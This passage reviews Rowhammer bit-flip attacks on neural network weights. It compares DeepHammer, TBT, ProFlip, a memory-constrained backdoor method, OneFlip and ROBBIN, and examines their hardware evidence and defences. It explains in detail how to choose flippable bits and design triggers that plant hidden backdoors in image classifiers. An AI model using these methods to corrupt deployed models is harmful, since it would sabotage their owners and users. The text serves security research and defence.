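
In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) tested that assumption on a desktop computer with DDR3, an older generation of memory. They first measured the flip profile, a map of which bits of a memory module can be flipped and in which direction. This took about five hours for each of the module's 16 banks, and the profile contained roughly 600,000 bits.

The search then had to choose from the bit flips that this memory could produce. A memory page has 32,768 bit positions. To change the bit at position 4,847 of a page of weights from 1 to 0, for example, the attacker needs a physical page whose cell at that position flips from 1 to 0, and has to get the weights stored there. The DeepHammer search therefore keeps several candidate bits from each layer instead of one, ranks them by the damage they do, and works down the list until it reaches a bit that the profile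 allows. It also flips at most one bit in each page of weights and never uses the same physical page twice. A search took about two minutes.

Yao and colleagues ran it on 12 combinations of network and task, including two networks that recognise spoken commands. The table shows the smallest number of flips they found for each combination. If Rakin and colleagues attacked the same design on the same task, the table also shows the count from their unconstrained search.

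| Network | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips, Yao and colleagues | Flips, Rakin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Clothes | 90.2% | 10.0% | 3 | |
| VGG-11 | Speech | 96.4% | 3.4% | 5 | |
| VGG-13 | Speech | 96.4% | 3.3% | 7 | |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 10.9% | 21 | 10 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 10.5% | 5 | |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 10.3% | 3 | |
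| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 10.8% | 13 | 15 |
| SqueezeNet | ImageNet | 57.0% | 0.16% | 18 | |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 72.0% | 0.19% | 2 | |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.5% | 0.19% | 24 | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 72.8% | 0.18% | 23 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.6% | 0.17% | 23 | 11 |

The search calculated the final accuracies in this table by assuming that every chosen bit flipped. The clearest hardware results are for VGG-16, for which Yao and colleagues tried three lists of bits on the test machine. Flipping 13 bits took 66 seconds and left an accuracy of 10.82%. Flipping 18 bits took 82 seconds and left 10.70%, and flipping 20 took 96 seconds and left 10.88%. The 13-bit result matches the calculation to two decimal places, as expected if the machine flipped exactly those bits.

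For the other networks, Yao and colleagues report how long the physical attack took but give no separate accuracy figure. Every attack finished in under ten minutes, excluding the hours spent mapping the memory, which an attacker can do in advance. They don't give a success rate over repeated attempts, so it is unclear how often the attack failed.

After the flips, the networks put almost all inputs into a single class rather than guessing at random. A network that always gives the same answer is right only as often as that class appears in the test set. This probably explains why the speech networks fell to about 3%, when guessing among their 12 classes would give 8%. The attacker can also choose the class, though this is still much cruder than a backdoor. When Yao and colleagues gave the search only images from one class, 18 flips made ResNet-20 assign 99.63% of all test images to it.

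More than 70% of the flips in VGG-16 went from 1 to 0, the opposite of the direction that Hong and colleagues had found so damaging in floating-point networks. In two's complement the top bit is 1 for negative weights, so clearing it adds 128 steps and turns, for example, −20 into 108. A simulation that tested only 0-to-1 flips, following the rule from floating-point networks, would miss most of the damaging flips in VGG-16.

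### What the memory constraint cost

The constraint appears to have roughly doubled the number of flips for the three ImageNet ResNets. These networks give the fairest comparison between the two papers because both teams started from publicly available trained versions and quantised them afterward. The true gap may be somewhat larger, since Rakin and colleagues report medians, while Yao and colleagues report the lowest count they found.

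But much of this gap may come from the rule of one flip per page rather than from the memory itself. Yao and colleagues found that the most harmful bits cluster in the first and last few layers. The first layer of ResNet-18 has 9,408 weights, which fill little more than two pages, so the rule allows only three or four flips there. Rakin and colleagues had no limit on flips in that layer. Yao and colleagues described the rule as a limitation of their implementation and expected that lifting it would make the attack more efficient.

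When they removed the system constraints from their own search, it needed 20 flips for ResNet-20, only one fewer than with the constraints. Rakin and colleagues needed 10 flips on a separately trained ResNet-20, so the difference between 10 and 21 is due more to the networks than to the memory. For VGG-16, the constrained attack needed fewer flips than the unconstrained one.

The module they used also had unusually many flippable bits, 600,000 in all. If these were spread evenly, about 18 physical pages would have a flippable bit at any given position in the page, nine for each flip direction. Almost any flip the search selected would then be available somewhere in the module.

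To estimate how the attack would work on memory with fewer flippable bits, Yao and colleagues randomly discarded most of the flip profile and reran the search on four CIFAR-10 networks. With 10% of the bits left, all four attacks still worked. With 1% left, ResNet-20's accuracy after the attack was 15.75%. With 0.1% left, the attacks succeeded on AlexNet and VGG-11 but failed on ResNet-20 and VGG-16. The 0.1% sample contained about 600 flippable bits, which cover less than 2% of the bit positions in a page.

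ResNet-20 was the hardest to attack because it is small. Its 270,000 weights fill only about 66 pages, whereas those of VGG-16 fill more than 30,000. A large network usually has another bit nearly as good if the best one isn't available. These results are simulations based on a thinned-out copy of one profile of measured flips, not tests of less vulnerable modules.

The physical tests also revealed two problems that a simulation of chosen flips would have missed. First, an attempt to flip one bit could easily flip another (a collateral flip), because more than 60% of the vulnerable pages had at least two flippable bits. Second, Yao and colleagues found that collateral flips reduced the damage, so they had to develop a way to flip only the bits they wanted. Collateral flips would not have hindered the attacks that Hong and colleagues simulated, in which a single flipped exponent bit overwhelms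 everything else.

The other problem was that the flip profile could go out of date. After some restarts, cells that had flipped from 1 to 0 flipped from 0 to 1, or the reverse, because the memory controller encodes data before storing it and the encoding can change at each restart. The positions of the vulnerable cells stayed the same, so Yao and colleagues only had to recheck the flip directions, which took minutes. Without that check, an attack planned from an old profile would have failed, even on the same module.

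### Counting flips without a budget

By 2022, the usual measure of a quantised network's vulnerability was the number of bit flips needed to reduce its accuracy to random guessing. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this is a poor measure. Their first objection is that studies rarely limit how many flips the attacker may use. Rakin and colleagues included a maximum when they originally defined the attack, but their experiments count flips until the network is useless. In practice, every fault takes effort to induce, whether with Rowhammer or with the laser later used to apply a version of the search to a microcontroller. Each extra fault also gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

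Hector and colleagues trained ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 five times each, changing only the random starting weights. They then attacked each trained network in software, using five different sets of images. The table gives the lowest and highest average number of flips among the five training runs.

| Accuracy after the attack | ResNet-20 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
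| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

Lowering VGG-11's accuracy to 11% took three to six times as many bit flips as lowering it to 25%, although a network that is right a quarter of the time is already useless. The drop from 25% to 11% also produced most of the variation in the number of flips. Even for a single trained VGG-11, the count could depend heavily on which images the search used. In the worst case, the average was 113 flips, with a standard deviation of 52. Hector and colleagues recommend either limiting the number of flips or reporting results at several levels of damage.

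DeepHammer needed only three flips for VGG-11, which is very strange given these figures. An attacker confined to the flippable bits of a real module shouldn't do more than ten times better than one who can choose any bit. The difference must come mostly from the networks. Hector and colleagues examined another VGG-11, which He, Rakin and colleagues had released with a 2020 paper on defences, and its accuracy collapsed after only 10 flips. In each layer, all the weights were close to zero except one with a magnitude of about 3. Since the largest weight sets the step size, flipping the top bit of any weight in such a layer changes it by about 3, which is far larger than almost all the other weights. None of the five networks that Hector and colleagues trained had this pattern. The VGG-11 in DeepHammer may have had a similar weakness.

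Training settings can matter as much as the starting weights. Hector and colleagues compared two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. The choice made no difference for ResNet-20. For VGG-11, the lower rate meant that almost 20 more bit flips were needed to cut accuracy to 20%. For a fully connected network that recognises digits, the counts for the two rates differed by about 45 flips. So if a defence raises the count by 20 flips, the improvement could easily come from the training settings rather than the defence.

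Fully connected networks, in which every neuron in a layer receives every output of the previous layer, also exposed a weakness in the search. At the lower learning rate, the search put all of its flips into the last layer, whereas in convolutional networks it had favoured the first layers. When Hector and colleagues added a convolutional layer to the front of the network, the search still concentrated almost entirely on the last layer. But when they forced it to attack only the new first layer, it needed over 50 fewer flips to bring accuracy down to 20%.

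The search missed the better attack because it evaluates one flip at a time. A single flip raises the loss most in the last layer, but several flips together do more harm in the first. The standard search therefore doesn't always find the worst case, even when it can flip any bit, and a network can look more robust in simulation than it is. Restricting the search to the first layer doesn't always help. On the fully connected network without the extra layer, the restricted attack needed about 40 more flips. Hector and colleagues advise running both kinds of attack.

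## Backdoors planned in software and the bits real memory can flip

The owner of a network will soon notice if its accuracy collapses, but a backdoor stays hidden until the attacker supplies an input containing a trigger, such as a small patterned square in the corner of a picture. Attackers usually create backdoors by tampering with training. In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) proposed a way to add one to a trained network by flipping bits in its weights.

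The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron for each class, and TBT changes only weights that feed the neuron of the attacker's chosen class. It finds which of that neuron's inputs matter most and designs a trigger that makes those inputs large. It then retrains the weights on those inputs so that ordinary pictures keep their correct labels while pictures with the trigger are assigned to the chosen class. The bits that differ between the old and new weights are the ones to flip.

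On an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 84 bit flips in 24 weights gave an attack success rate of 92% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 82.3%. Keeping clean accuracy at 89% took 413 flips in 97 weights.

As with their earlier bit-flip attack, Rakin and colleagues did not flip these bits in real memory but assumed that an attacker who has mapped the memory "can flip any targeted single bit". That assumption nearly holds for one bit, but TBT needs dozens of flips in a small stretch of memory.

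Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) considered TBT impractical because it needed so many flips. Their method, *ProFlip*, changes one parameter at a time, trying a range of values and keeping the one that best serves the backdoor. On ResNet-18, it reached an attack success rate of 97.9% with only 12 flips, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.3%. All 12 flips were in two weights, five bits in one and seven in the other. For the easiest target class, four flips in a single weight gave a 96.9% success rate.

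But Chen and colleagues also assumed that Rowhammer could flip any bit they wanted, and they tested the attack only in software. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) describes an attack that depends on the same assumption and makes a network misclassify one particular image without a trigger.

### How many chosen bits a page can supply

Tol, Islam and colleagues checked this assumption against real memory in *Toward Realistic Backdoor Injection Attacks on DNNs using Rowhammer* (2021), later revised as *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2023). They spent 94 minutes mapping 128 megabytes of a DDR3 module and found 381,962 cells that Rowhammer could flip, about 0.036% of the roughly 1.07 billion cells they mapped.

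As in DeepHammer, to flip one bit, the attacker needs a physical page with a flippable cell at the same position. To flip two bits in the same page of weights, the attacker needs a single physical page with flippable cells at both positions.

Tol and colleagues calculated the chance of finding such a page, assuming that flippable cells are spread evenly:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

q = n/S × (n − 1)/(S − 1) × …, with one factor for each required bit

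Here S is the number of bits in a page (32,768), n is the number of flippable cells in a page, which Tol and colleagues put at 34, and N is the number of physical pages the attacker has mapped. The 128 megabytes also happen to contain 32,768 pages.

For one required bit, q is 34/32,768, or about 0.001. The attacker can expect about 34 of the 32,768 pages to be suitable, so finding at least one is almost certain. For two bits, q falls to about one in a million, and P is 3.4%. For three bits, q is about one in a billion, and P is 0.003%.

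The figure of 34 flippable cells per page does not match the measurement of 381,962 cells in 32,768 pages, which is about 12 per page. Tol and colleagues derived it from an average of 67 flips per memory row, and they may have counted only the rows in which flips occurred. The formula also counts cells that flip in either direction, but the attacker needs a particular direction, and only about half of the cells flip that way. The table compares their calculation with one that uses six suitable cells per page.

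| Bits needed in one page | Chance with 34 cells per page | Chance with six cells per page in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.003% | less than 0.0001% |

Both corrections make the attacker's task harder, so the conclusion still holds. The flip profile also supports it, since Tol and colleagues always found a matching page when they needed one flip but never when they needed several in the same page.

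The result depends on how much memory the attacker maps. The module holds two gigabytes, 16 times as much as they searched. By their formula, mapping all of it would raise the chance of finding a suitable page for two bits to 42%, but would take about 25 hours at the same speed. For three bits, the chance would still be only 0.05%. The revised version also applies the formula to a DDR4 module with more flippable cells. On that module, 2,200 pages, or about nine megabytes, made a single flip almost certain but gave only a 2% chance for two bits.

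The calculation also suggests that removing DeepHammer's limit of one flip per page would have helped Yao and colleagues less than they expected, at least on memory like this.

### Why attacks on the last layer fail

TBT does badly under this limit because its target bits are close together. The last layer of ResNet-18 has 512 inputs, so at eight bits per weight, the weights for one class take up 512 neighbouring bytes, an eighth of a page. All 84 of TBT's flips have to fall within those bytes, and an average page has fewer than 84 flippable cells in total.

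The problem remains in a larger network. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs and a thousand classes, so it fills hundreds of pages, but the weights for one class take up only half a page. Tol and colleagues found that TBT's 543 planned flips for this network were all in one page.

ProFlip needs far fewer flips, but they are packed even more tightly. The formula gives a chance of about three in 100 billion of finding a page that could supply the five flips for just one of ProFlip's two weights. Even the four-flip attack on the easiest class has a chance of about three in 100 million. Ten flips in ten different pages are much easier to produce than four in one weight, so the total number of flips, which Chen and colleagues had worked to reduce, is a poor guide to whether an attack is practical.

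### The match rate and the ResNet-20 test

To measure how much of a plan survives on real memory, Tol and colleagues introduced the match rate:

match rate = planned flips that the module can produce / all planned flips × 100%

The revised version also corrects for unwanted flips. A match rate applies only to one memory module.

They compared TBT with adding a backdoor by retraining either every weight in the network or only the last layer. They also tested two methods of their own. One changes at most one weight per page but may flip several of its bits. The other, the full constrained method, flips at most one bit per page. The table gives the 2021 results for an 8-bit ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10.

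| Method | Planned flips | Planned attack success | Flips left | Attack success with those flips | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining all weights | 172,891 | 99.98% | 33 | 2.69% | 0.02% |
| Retraining the last layer | 2,238 | 97.10% | 1 | 2.96% | 0.04% |
| TBT | 44 | 95.43% | 1 | 4.81% | 2.27% |
| One weight per page | 22 | 99.55% | 5 | 14.70% | 22.73% |
| One bit per page | 10 | 94.62% | 10 | 94.62% | 100% |

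The revised version gives slightly lower attack success rates on real memory. TBT's success rate falls from 95.43% to 4.71%, and the constrained method reaches 92.67% with its ten flips. That method lowers clean accuracy from 91.78% to about 89%.

The constrained method succeeds because it respects the memory's limits during training instead of applying them afterward. Training minimises

total loss = (1 − α) × loss on clean images + α × loss on images with the trigger

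where the trigger term treats the attacker's class as the correct answer and α is 0.5. The method divides the network's pages into as many groups as there are flips allowed, and in each group it selects the weight with the largest gradient. It then trains only those weights, and adjusts the trigger at the same time.

A retrained weight can still differ from the original in several bits. The method therefore pauses training every 100 rounds, keeps the highest changed bit in each weight and restores the rest. For example, if training changes a four-bit weight from 1101 to 1010, the last three bits differ, and keeping only the highest change gives 1001. The loss jumps after each restoration, but further training brings it down again.

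TBT has no such way to recover when most of its flips turn out to be impossible. A finished backdoor can lose effectiveness quickly when some of its weight changes are undone. In another experiment, Tol and colleagues retrained all the weights of a ResNet-18 and got an attack success rate of 99.88%. They then restored the original weights, starting with those that had the smallest gradients. Restoring 1% of the weights cut the rate to 76.11%, and restoring half cut it to 34.15%.

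On ResNet-18, the constrained method's plan contained 99 flips and TBT's contained 95, so its advantage there did not come from using fewer flips. For two larger networks trained on ImageNet, the constrained method needed almost 1,500 flips each, nearly three times as many as TBT. The revised version reports attack success of up to 96.2% on these networks, with clean accuracy falling by up to 7.2%.

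### Which figures came from hardware

All the planned figures come from software, as do the "real memory" results for TBT and the other methods that failed. Tol and colleagues took each list of planned flips, kept at most one flip per page, changed the other bits back and ran the test images. The flip profile came from a real module, but nobody hammered memory holding a network to produce TBT's planned flips, so the 4.71% is a calculated result. This is reasonable, since the module could not have produced the missing flips anyway.

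For the constrained method, they report running Rowhammer while ResNet-20 was loaded in memory. This was an end-to-end test, which they describe as the first on hardware for a backdoor of this kind. It is much less clear that they measured the other networks the same way.

In the 2021 version, the results on real memory for all five ResNets match the planned ones to the last decimal place. That would happen if every planned flip occurred and no others did, but also if the researchers copied the planned figures. In the revised version, for every network, attack success on real memory is 0.9794 times the planned figure and clean accuracy is 0.9759 times the planned figure.

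Five separate hardware experiments would be unlikely to agree so closely, so Tol and colleagues probably applied a single correction to all five networks, perhaps one they had measured in a single test. The same factor accounts for the change in TBT's result from 4.81% to 4.71%, although that result was calculated. The figure of 92.67% for ResNet-20 may therefore be a direct measurement, but the table alone is not enough to confirm this. The conclusion of the revised version also presents 92.95% clean accuracy and 95.26% attack success as hardware results, although these are the planned figures for ResNet-18.

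The attack times are also partly calculated. Hammering one row took 400 milliseconds, and Tol and colleagues suggest multiplying this by the number of flips. Ten flips would take about four seconds and 1,500 about ten minutes, not counting the mapping beforehand.

Unusually for this field, they also report a hardware attack that failed. Plundervolt, a known attack, uses software to lower a processor's supply voltage until some multiplications give wrong answers. Neural networks seemed an obvious target because they consist largely of multiplications. They first caused errors in a simple test program, but the same conditions caused none in a running network, whether its weights were quantised or in floating point.

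They explain that the errors appear only when the second number in a multiplication is larger than 65,535, while the values in an 8-bit network don't exceed 255. PyTorch's matrix multiplication produced errors only when they used it to multiply the same two single numbers repeatedly, with one of them above 65,535. A simulation that changed the results of random multiplications would have made this attack look feasible.

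### Whether the comparison is fair

TBT's designers never claimed that their flips would work under a limit of one per page. To apply that limit, Tol and colleagues kept the flip with the largest gradient in each page, but they did not redesign the trigger or retrain anything around the flips they kept. A TBT attacker who knew the limit would have planned differently, so 4.71% understates what such an attacker could achieve.

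Adapting TBT probably wouldn't have made it work, though. An attack confined to the weights of one class can use only one page, or two if those weights cross a page boundary. To get more flips, the attacker would have to change other layers, and the result would look much like the constrained method. The comparison fairly tests whether the published plans would work on this module, but it doesn't show that the ideas behind them are useless.

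The method that changes one weight per page is a fairer comparison, because it also uses every layer and designs the trigger during training. Its attack success on ResNet-20 fell from 99.55% to 14.70% once Tol and colleagues removed the extra flips within each weight. This shows the value of limiting each weight to one changed bit during training. But the comparison is still somewhat uneven, because this method had only five flips left and the constrained method had ten. On ResNet-18, the counts were 11 and 99.

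Tol and colleagues criticise ProFlip's assumption but did not run ProFlip in their experiments, so its failure on real memory is a prediction from the page calculation. The prediction is safe for the published list of 12 flips, but it is unknown whether a version of ProFlip limited to one bit per weight would work.

Another problem is that a well-designed trigger can fool a network that nobody has tampered with. When Chen and colleagues tested ProFlip's trigger on ResNet-18 before flipping any bits, it sent 50.96% of images to the chosen class. TBT's trigger may likewise account for nearly all of its 49.13% attack success rate on ResNet-18 in the 2021 results, where only one flip was left.

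Tol and colleagues don't report how well their trigger works without any flips, so it is hard to say how much of the 92.67% comes from Rowhammer. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the constrained method on three other modules and got between 83.1% and 87.0%. They also found that their own trigger alone reached 62% on an 8-bit ResNet-20. The trigger in the 2021 tests was probably weaker, because the method with one weight per page produced its trigger in the same way and reached only 14.70% even with five flips.

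### What happened to existing defences

Several defences against bit flips depend on assumptions that the constrained method violates. DeepDyve runs a small checking network next to the main one and repeats the calculation whenever the two disagree. This works for brief errors, but Rowhammer's flips persist, so the repeated calculation gives the same wrong answer.

RADAR computes checksums over the top bits of the weights. Tol and colleagues argue that an attacker could avoid those bits by adding another restriction to the training, though they give no results for such an attack. Extending the checksums to every bit would slow ResNet-20 by an estimated 40%.

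Weight encoding, another way of detecting changed weights, keeps its overhead low by protecting only the most sensitive layers. The constrained method can flip bits in any layer, so the defender would have to protect them all. Tol and colleagues estimate that for ResNet-34 this would take 834 seconds of extra running time and 375 megabytes of storage, while the network's 8-bit weights take up about 22 megabytes. They scaled these estimates up from published figures and did not build the full defence.

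They did test weight reconstruction, which reduces the effect of a flipped bit by spreading the change over other weights. On ResNet-32, it cut the attack's success rate from 91.46% to 32.89% when the attacker didn't know about the defense, while clean accuracy stayed at 91.02%. But when they designed the attack for the defended network, the success rate rose to 94.04%, with clean accuracy of 89.51%. The initial 91.46% is the figure for the planned attack, which suggests that they ran these tests in software.

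Piecewise weight clustering, which adds a training penalty that pushes the weights into two clusters, did better. With 112 flips, the attacker could keep clean accuracy at 89.66%, but the attack success rate was only 43.42%. A more aggressive attack reached 98.49%, but clean accuracy fell to 9.9%, so the tampering was obvious even without the trigger. The defence therefore made a hidden backdoor much harder to create, but did not stop an attacker who only wanted to ruin the network.

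The most effective defence Tol and colleagues tested was to train the network with binary weights, each stored as a single bit. The network then fills fewer memory pages, so an attacker limited to one flip per page has fewer flips to use. Their binary ResNet-32 filled 65 pages, and 65 flips were not enough to create a backdoor. However, binary weights lower accuracy on ordinary images. The protection also depends on the limits of Rowhammer, and they warn that it may fail against faults that can flip several bits close together.

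## The same backdoor on different memory modules

Tol and colleagues' constrained method needed ten bit flips in ten pages for a small network and almost 1,500 for a large one. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) cut the number to one with OneFlip, the attack presented in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*. They describe it as the first to add a backdoor to a full-precision network while it is in use. TBT needed more than 2,000 flips when they adapted it to the same kind of network. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a similar one-bit attack called SOLEFLIP.

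### One flip in a floating-point weight

OneFlip changes a weight in the last layer, where each weight connects one neuron of the previous layer to one class. The attack flips one of the weight's lower seven exponent bits, because flipping the top one would make the weight so large that the network stopped working. A weight is suitable if it is positive, its top exponent bit is 0 and exactly one of the other seven is 0. Flipping that 0 turns the exponent into 01111111, which stands for 2^0, so the new weight is at least 1 and less than 2. For example, the weight 0.75 has the exponent 01111110 and becomes 1.5. A weight between 1/16 and 1/8 is also suitable, and the flip multiplies it by 16.

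The new weight is larger than nearly all others in the layer, but it makes little difference on ordinary images. If the neuron's output is 0.1, a weight of 1.5 adds only 0.15 to the score of the attacker's class. Li and colleagues therefore choose the weight first, then design a trigger that makes that neuron respond strongly. If the trigger raises the output to 10, the weight adds 15 to the score, which is usually enough for the attacker's class to win.

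The table shows their results for four networks, including a vision transformer (ViT) and a network trained on traffic signs. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Network | Task | Attack success | Loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) | Success of the trigger without the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 99.96% | 0.01 | 14.26% |
| VGG-16 | Traffic signs | 99.35% | 0.16 | 4.57% |
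| PreAct-ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 99.93% | 0.05 | 1.36% |
| ViT-B-16 | ImageNet | 99.33% | 0.003 | 0.65% |

The trigger has very little effect without the flip, whereas ProFlip's trigger fooled an untouched network about half the time. But the averages cover only weights for which, on 1,024 sample images, the flip lowered accuracy by no more than 0.1% and the trigger worked every time. This selection is reasonable because an attacker can choose the weight, but a randomly chosen suitable weight would do worse.

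The argument that the attack is feasible depends on how many weights the attacker can choose from. Li and colleagues mapped memory on two machines, one with DDR3 and one with DDR4, and found 22,918 flippable cells. Of these, 11,660 flip from 0 to 1, as OneFlip requires. Even if all of them had been in one machine and evenly spread, they would have covered only about 30% of the bit positions in a page, so the attacker could not have flipped the required bit in most individual weights. But the last layer of ResNet-18 has 789 suitable weights before the two tests are applied, with at least 69 for each class. At 30% coverage, ten candidates at different positions would give about a 97% chance that at least one matches a flippable cell.

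Li and colleagues also tested retraining as a defence. After the owner had trained the CIFAR-10 network a little further, an attacker who knew only the old weights succeeded about 13% of the time on average, no better than with the trigger alone. The best combination of weight and trigger still succeeded 99.9% of the time, but the attacker would have to find it by trial and error. They conclude that the practical risk "remains low", because the attacker needs a copy of the network and a program running on the same machine.

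Li and colleagues report flipping the bit on both kinds of memory and finding that the same cells could still flip after a restart. The percentages in the table, however, appear to come from software. The released code covers only the software stage, and running it gives the same 99.96% and 0.01 points for ResNet-18. In its worked example, one weight goes from about 0.107 to 1.71, clean accuracy goes from 86.43% to 86.40%, and the model gives the attacker's answer for every triggered image. The code changes only one bit, but an attack on real memory may flip others too.

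### OneFlip on three modules

Roy and colleagues ran OneFlip on three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. They mapped about 262,000 pages (one gigabyte) on each module, and the share of pages with at least one flippable bit ranged from 7.1% to 60.9%. Before the attack, their full-precision networks, trained on CIFAR-10, had clean accuracies of 90.21% (ResNet-20) and 93.34% (VGG-16).

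| Module | Vulnerable pages | ResNet-20, attack success | ResNet-20, clean accuracy | VGG-16, attack success | VGG-16, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | high | high | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 83.2% | 77.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 66.7% | 64.2% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

Roy and colleagues say that OneFlip performed well with ResNet-20 on the SK Hynix module, but they give no exact figures in the text. For VGG-16 on the same set of images, Li and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of 99.91% and a loss of 0.01 points. On the Micron module, the loss was about 41 points.

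Clean accuracy drops because hammering disturbs all the weak cells in a row, causing collateral flips. The top exponent bit of nearly every weight is 0, so a cell that flips from 0 to 1 has about a 1 in 32 chance of holding such a bit and making a weight enormous. If a page has ten such cells in random places, the chance that at least one does this is 27%. With 30 cells, it is 61%.

An enormous weight in the last layer does harm whether it is positive or negative, because no ReLU follows to remove negative sums. Whenever the neuron feeding that weight is active, a positive weight makes the network choose the weight's class, and a negative one stops the network from choosing it. Flips in the sign bit or lower exponent bits usually do less damage. Roy and colleagues don't list the bits that flipped, so it is unclear which kind of error caused the losses.

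The attack did not always do more damage on a more vulnerable module. VGG-16 lost the most accuracy on the Micron module, although the Samsung module had far more vulnerable pages. OneFlip needs only one page, so the damage depends largely on which other cells in that page happen to flip. A page holds 1,024 full-precision weights whatever the size of the network. This rules out Roy and colleagues' suggestion that the attack did more damage to VGG-16 than to ResNet-20 because each page holds more weights from a larger network.

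### Collateral flips in 8-bit networks

In an 8-bit network, a collateral flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps. Tol and colleagues found that these flips matter little, and the new tests largely support this for a big network. Roy and colleagues counted every flip when they ran the constrained method, which plans one flip per page, so the flips beyond one per page must have been collateral.

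| 8-bit network | Module | Pages hammered | Total flips | Collateral flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | SK Hynix | 45 | 100 | 55 |
| ResNet-20 | Micron | 50 | 115 | 65 |
| ResNet-20 | Samsung | 48 | 108 | 60 |
| VGG-16 | SK Hynix | 95 | 539 | 444 |
| VGG-16 | Micron | 112 | 3,409 | 3,297 |
| VGG-16 | Samsung | 105 | 3,341 | 3,236 |

VGG-16's clean accuracy fell only from 93.56% to an average of about 91.8%, even though more than 3,000 unplanned flips occurred on two of the modules. ResNet-20's fell much further, from 90.73% to an average of 80.4%, with only about 60 unplanned flips. ResNet-20 is a tiny network, and the attack hammered about three-quarters of its 66 pages.

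The backdoor worked poorly in VGG-16, probably because the planned flips were too weak for this network. Collateral flips do not explain the low attack success rate, which was between 62.8% and 63.1% on all three modules even though the Micron module produced seven times as many collateral flips as the SK Hynix one.

### Whether the reruns were fair

Roy and colleagues ran both rival methods themselves, and their versions may have performed worse than the originals. For ResNet-20, their version of the constrained method planned 45 to 50 flips and reached at most 87.0% attack success, whereas Tol and colleagues had reported 92.67% with ten flips.

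Every method used the same flip profile and the same trigger size and position, a ten-by-ten patch in the corner of a 32-by-32 image. This makes it easier to compare the choice of flips, but it puts OneFlip at a disadvantage. The original attack optimises both the trigger's pattern and the parts of the image it covers, to make one particular neuron respond as strongly as possible. A small patch in a fixed place may not produce as strong a response, so some of the fall in attack success could be due to the trigger rather than the memory.

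The clean accuracy figures are better evidence because they don't involve a trigger. Even so, a careful OneFlip attacker would look for a suitable weight that could be placed in a memory page with few other flippable cells. Roy and colleagues don't say whether they did this in their rerun. Finding one should be fairly easy on the SK Hynix module and harder on the Samsung one.

### Designing the backdoor around the flips

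Roy and colleagues' own method, ROBBIN, starts with the flip profile. For each page of the network, it estimates how much each vulnerable memory page would help the backdoor if all its flips occurred. It tests the 20 most promising memory pages in software by applying every flip and running test images, and keeps the page that raises attack success most without pushing clean accuracy below a set limit. If none helps, that page of the network goes into memory without flippable bits. The search ends once the backdoor is strong enough.

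ROBBIN therefore plans for bit flips that would be collateral in another attack. Its attack success rate was about 90% on all three modules, for both networks and both number formats, and Roy and colleagues say all of these results came from hardware. For the 8-bit ResNet-20, the attack needed 13 to 16 pages.

The backdoor lowered the clean accuracy of the two full-precision networks from 90% and 93% to about 85%. An owner who regularly measured accuracy could notice this drop, whereas a single clean flip would be almost invisible. The attacker also has to redesign the backdoor for every module.

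To test whether counting all the flips mattered, Roy and colleagues tried a version that counted only the wanted ones. They also tried a version that ignored the flip profile when ranking pages, and another that assigned pages at random. None of the three got above 50% attack success without sacrificing clean accuracy. That is little or no better than the trigger alone, which reached 49% on the full-precision ResNet-20 and 62% on the 8-bit one. The trigger's success on its own also means that the flips account for only part of ROBBIN's 90%.

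ROBBIN also worked on an 8-bit ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with an attack success rate of 97.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%. The starting accuracy of 88.8% is oddly high, since the ResNet-50 that Yao and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 75.6%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Memory shared with a graphics processor

Many computers have a graphics processor built into the same chip as the main processor, and the two share the same memory. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) attacked networks that ran on such a graphics processor. The hammering program ran on the main processor and changed the weights after the computer had prepared the network but before the first inference. The graphics processor then used the changed weights.

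They designed the backdoors with ROBBIN's method and tested three networks on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Weights | Flips | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 70 | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 319 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | Full precision | 359 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
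| VGG-16 | Full precision | 496 | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Full precision | 1,701 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

Wang and colleagues report that in all six cases, every targeted page went to the intended place in memory and every planned flip occurred. The hardware results should therefore be identical to those calculated during the design. The researchers tested only one Intel computer and don't say how often they repeated each attack.

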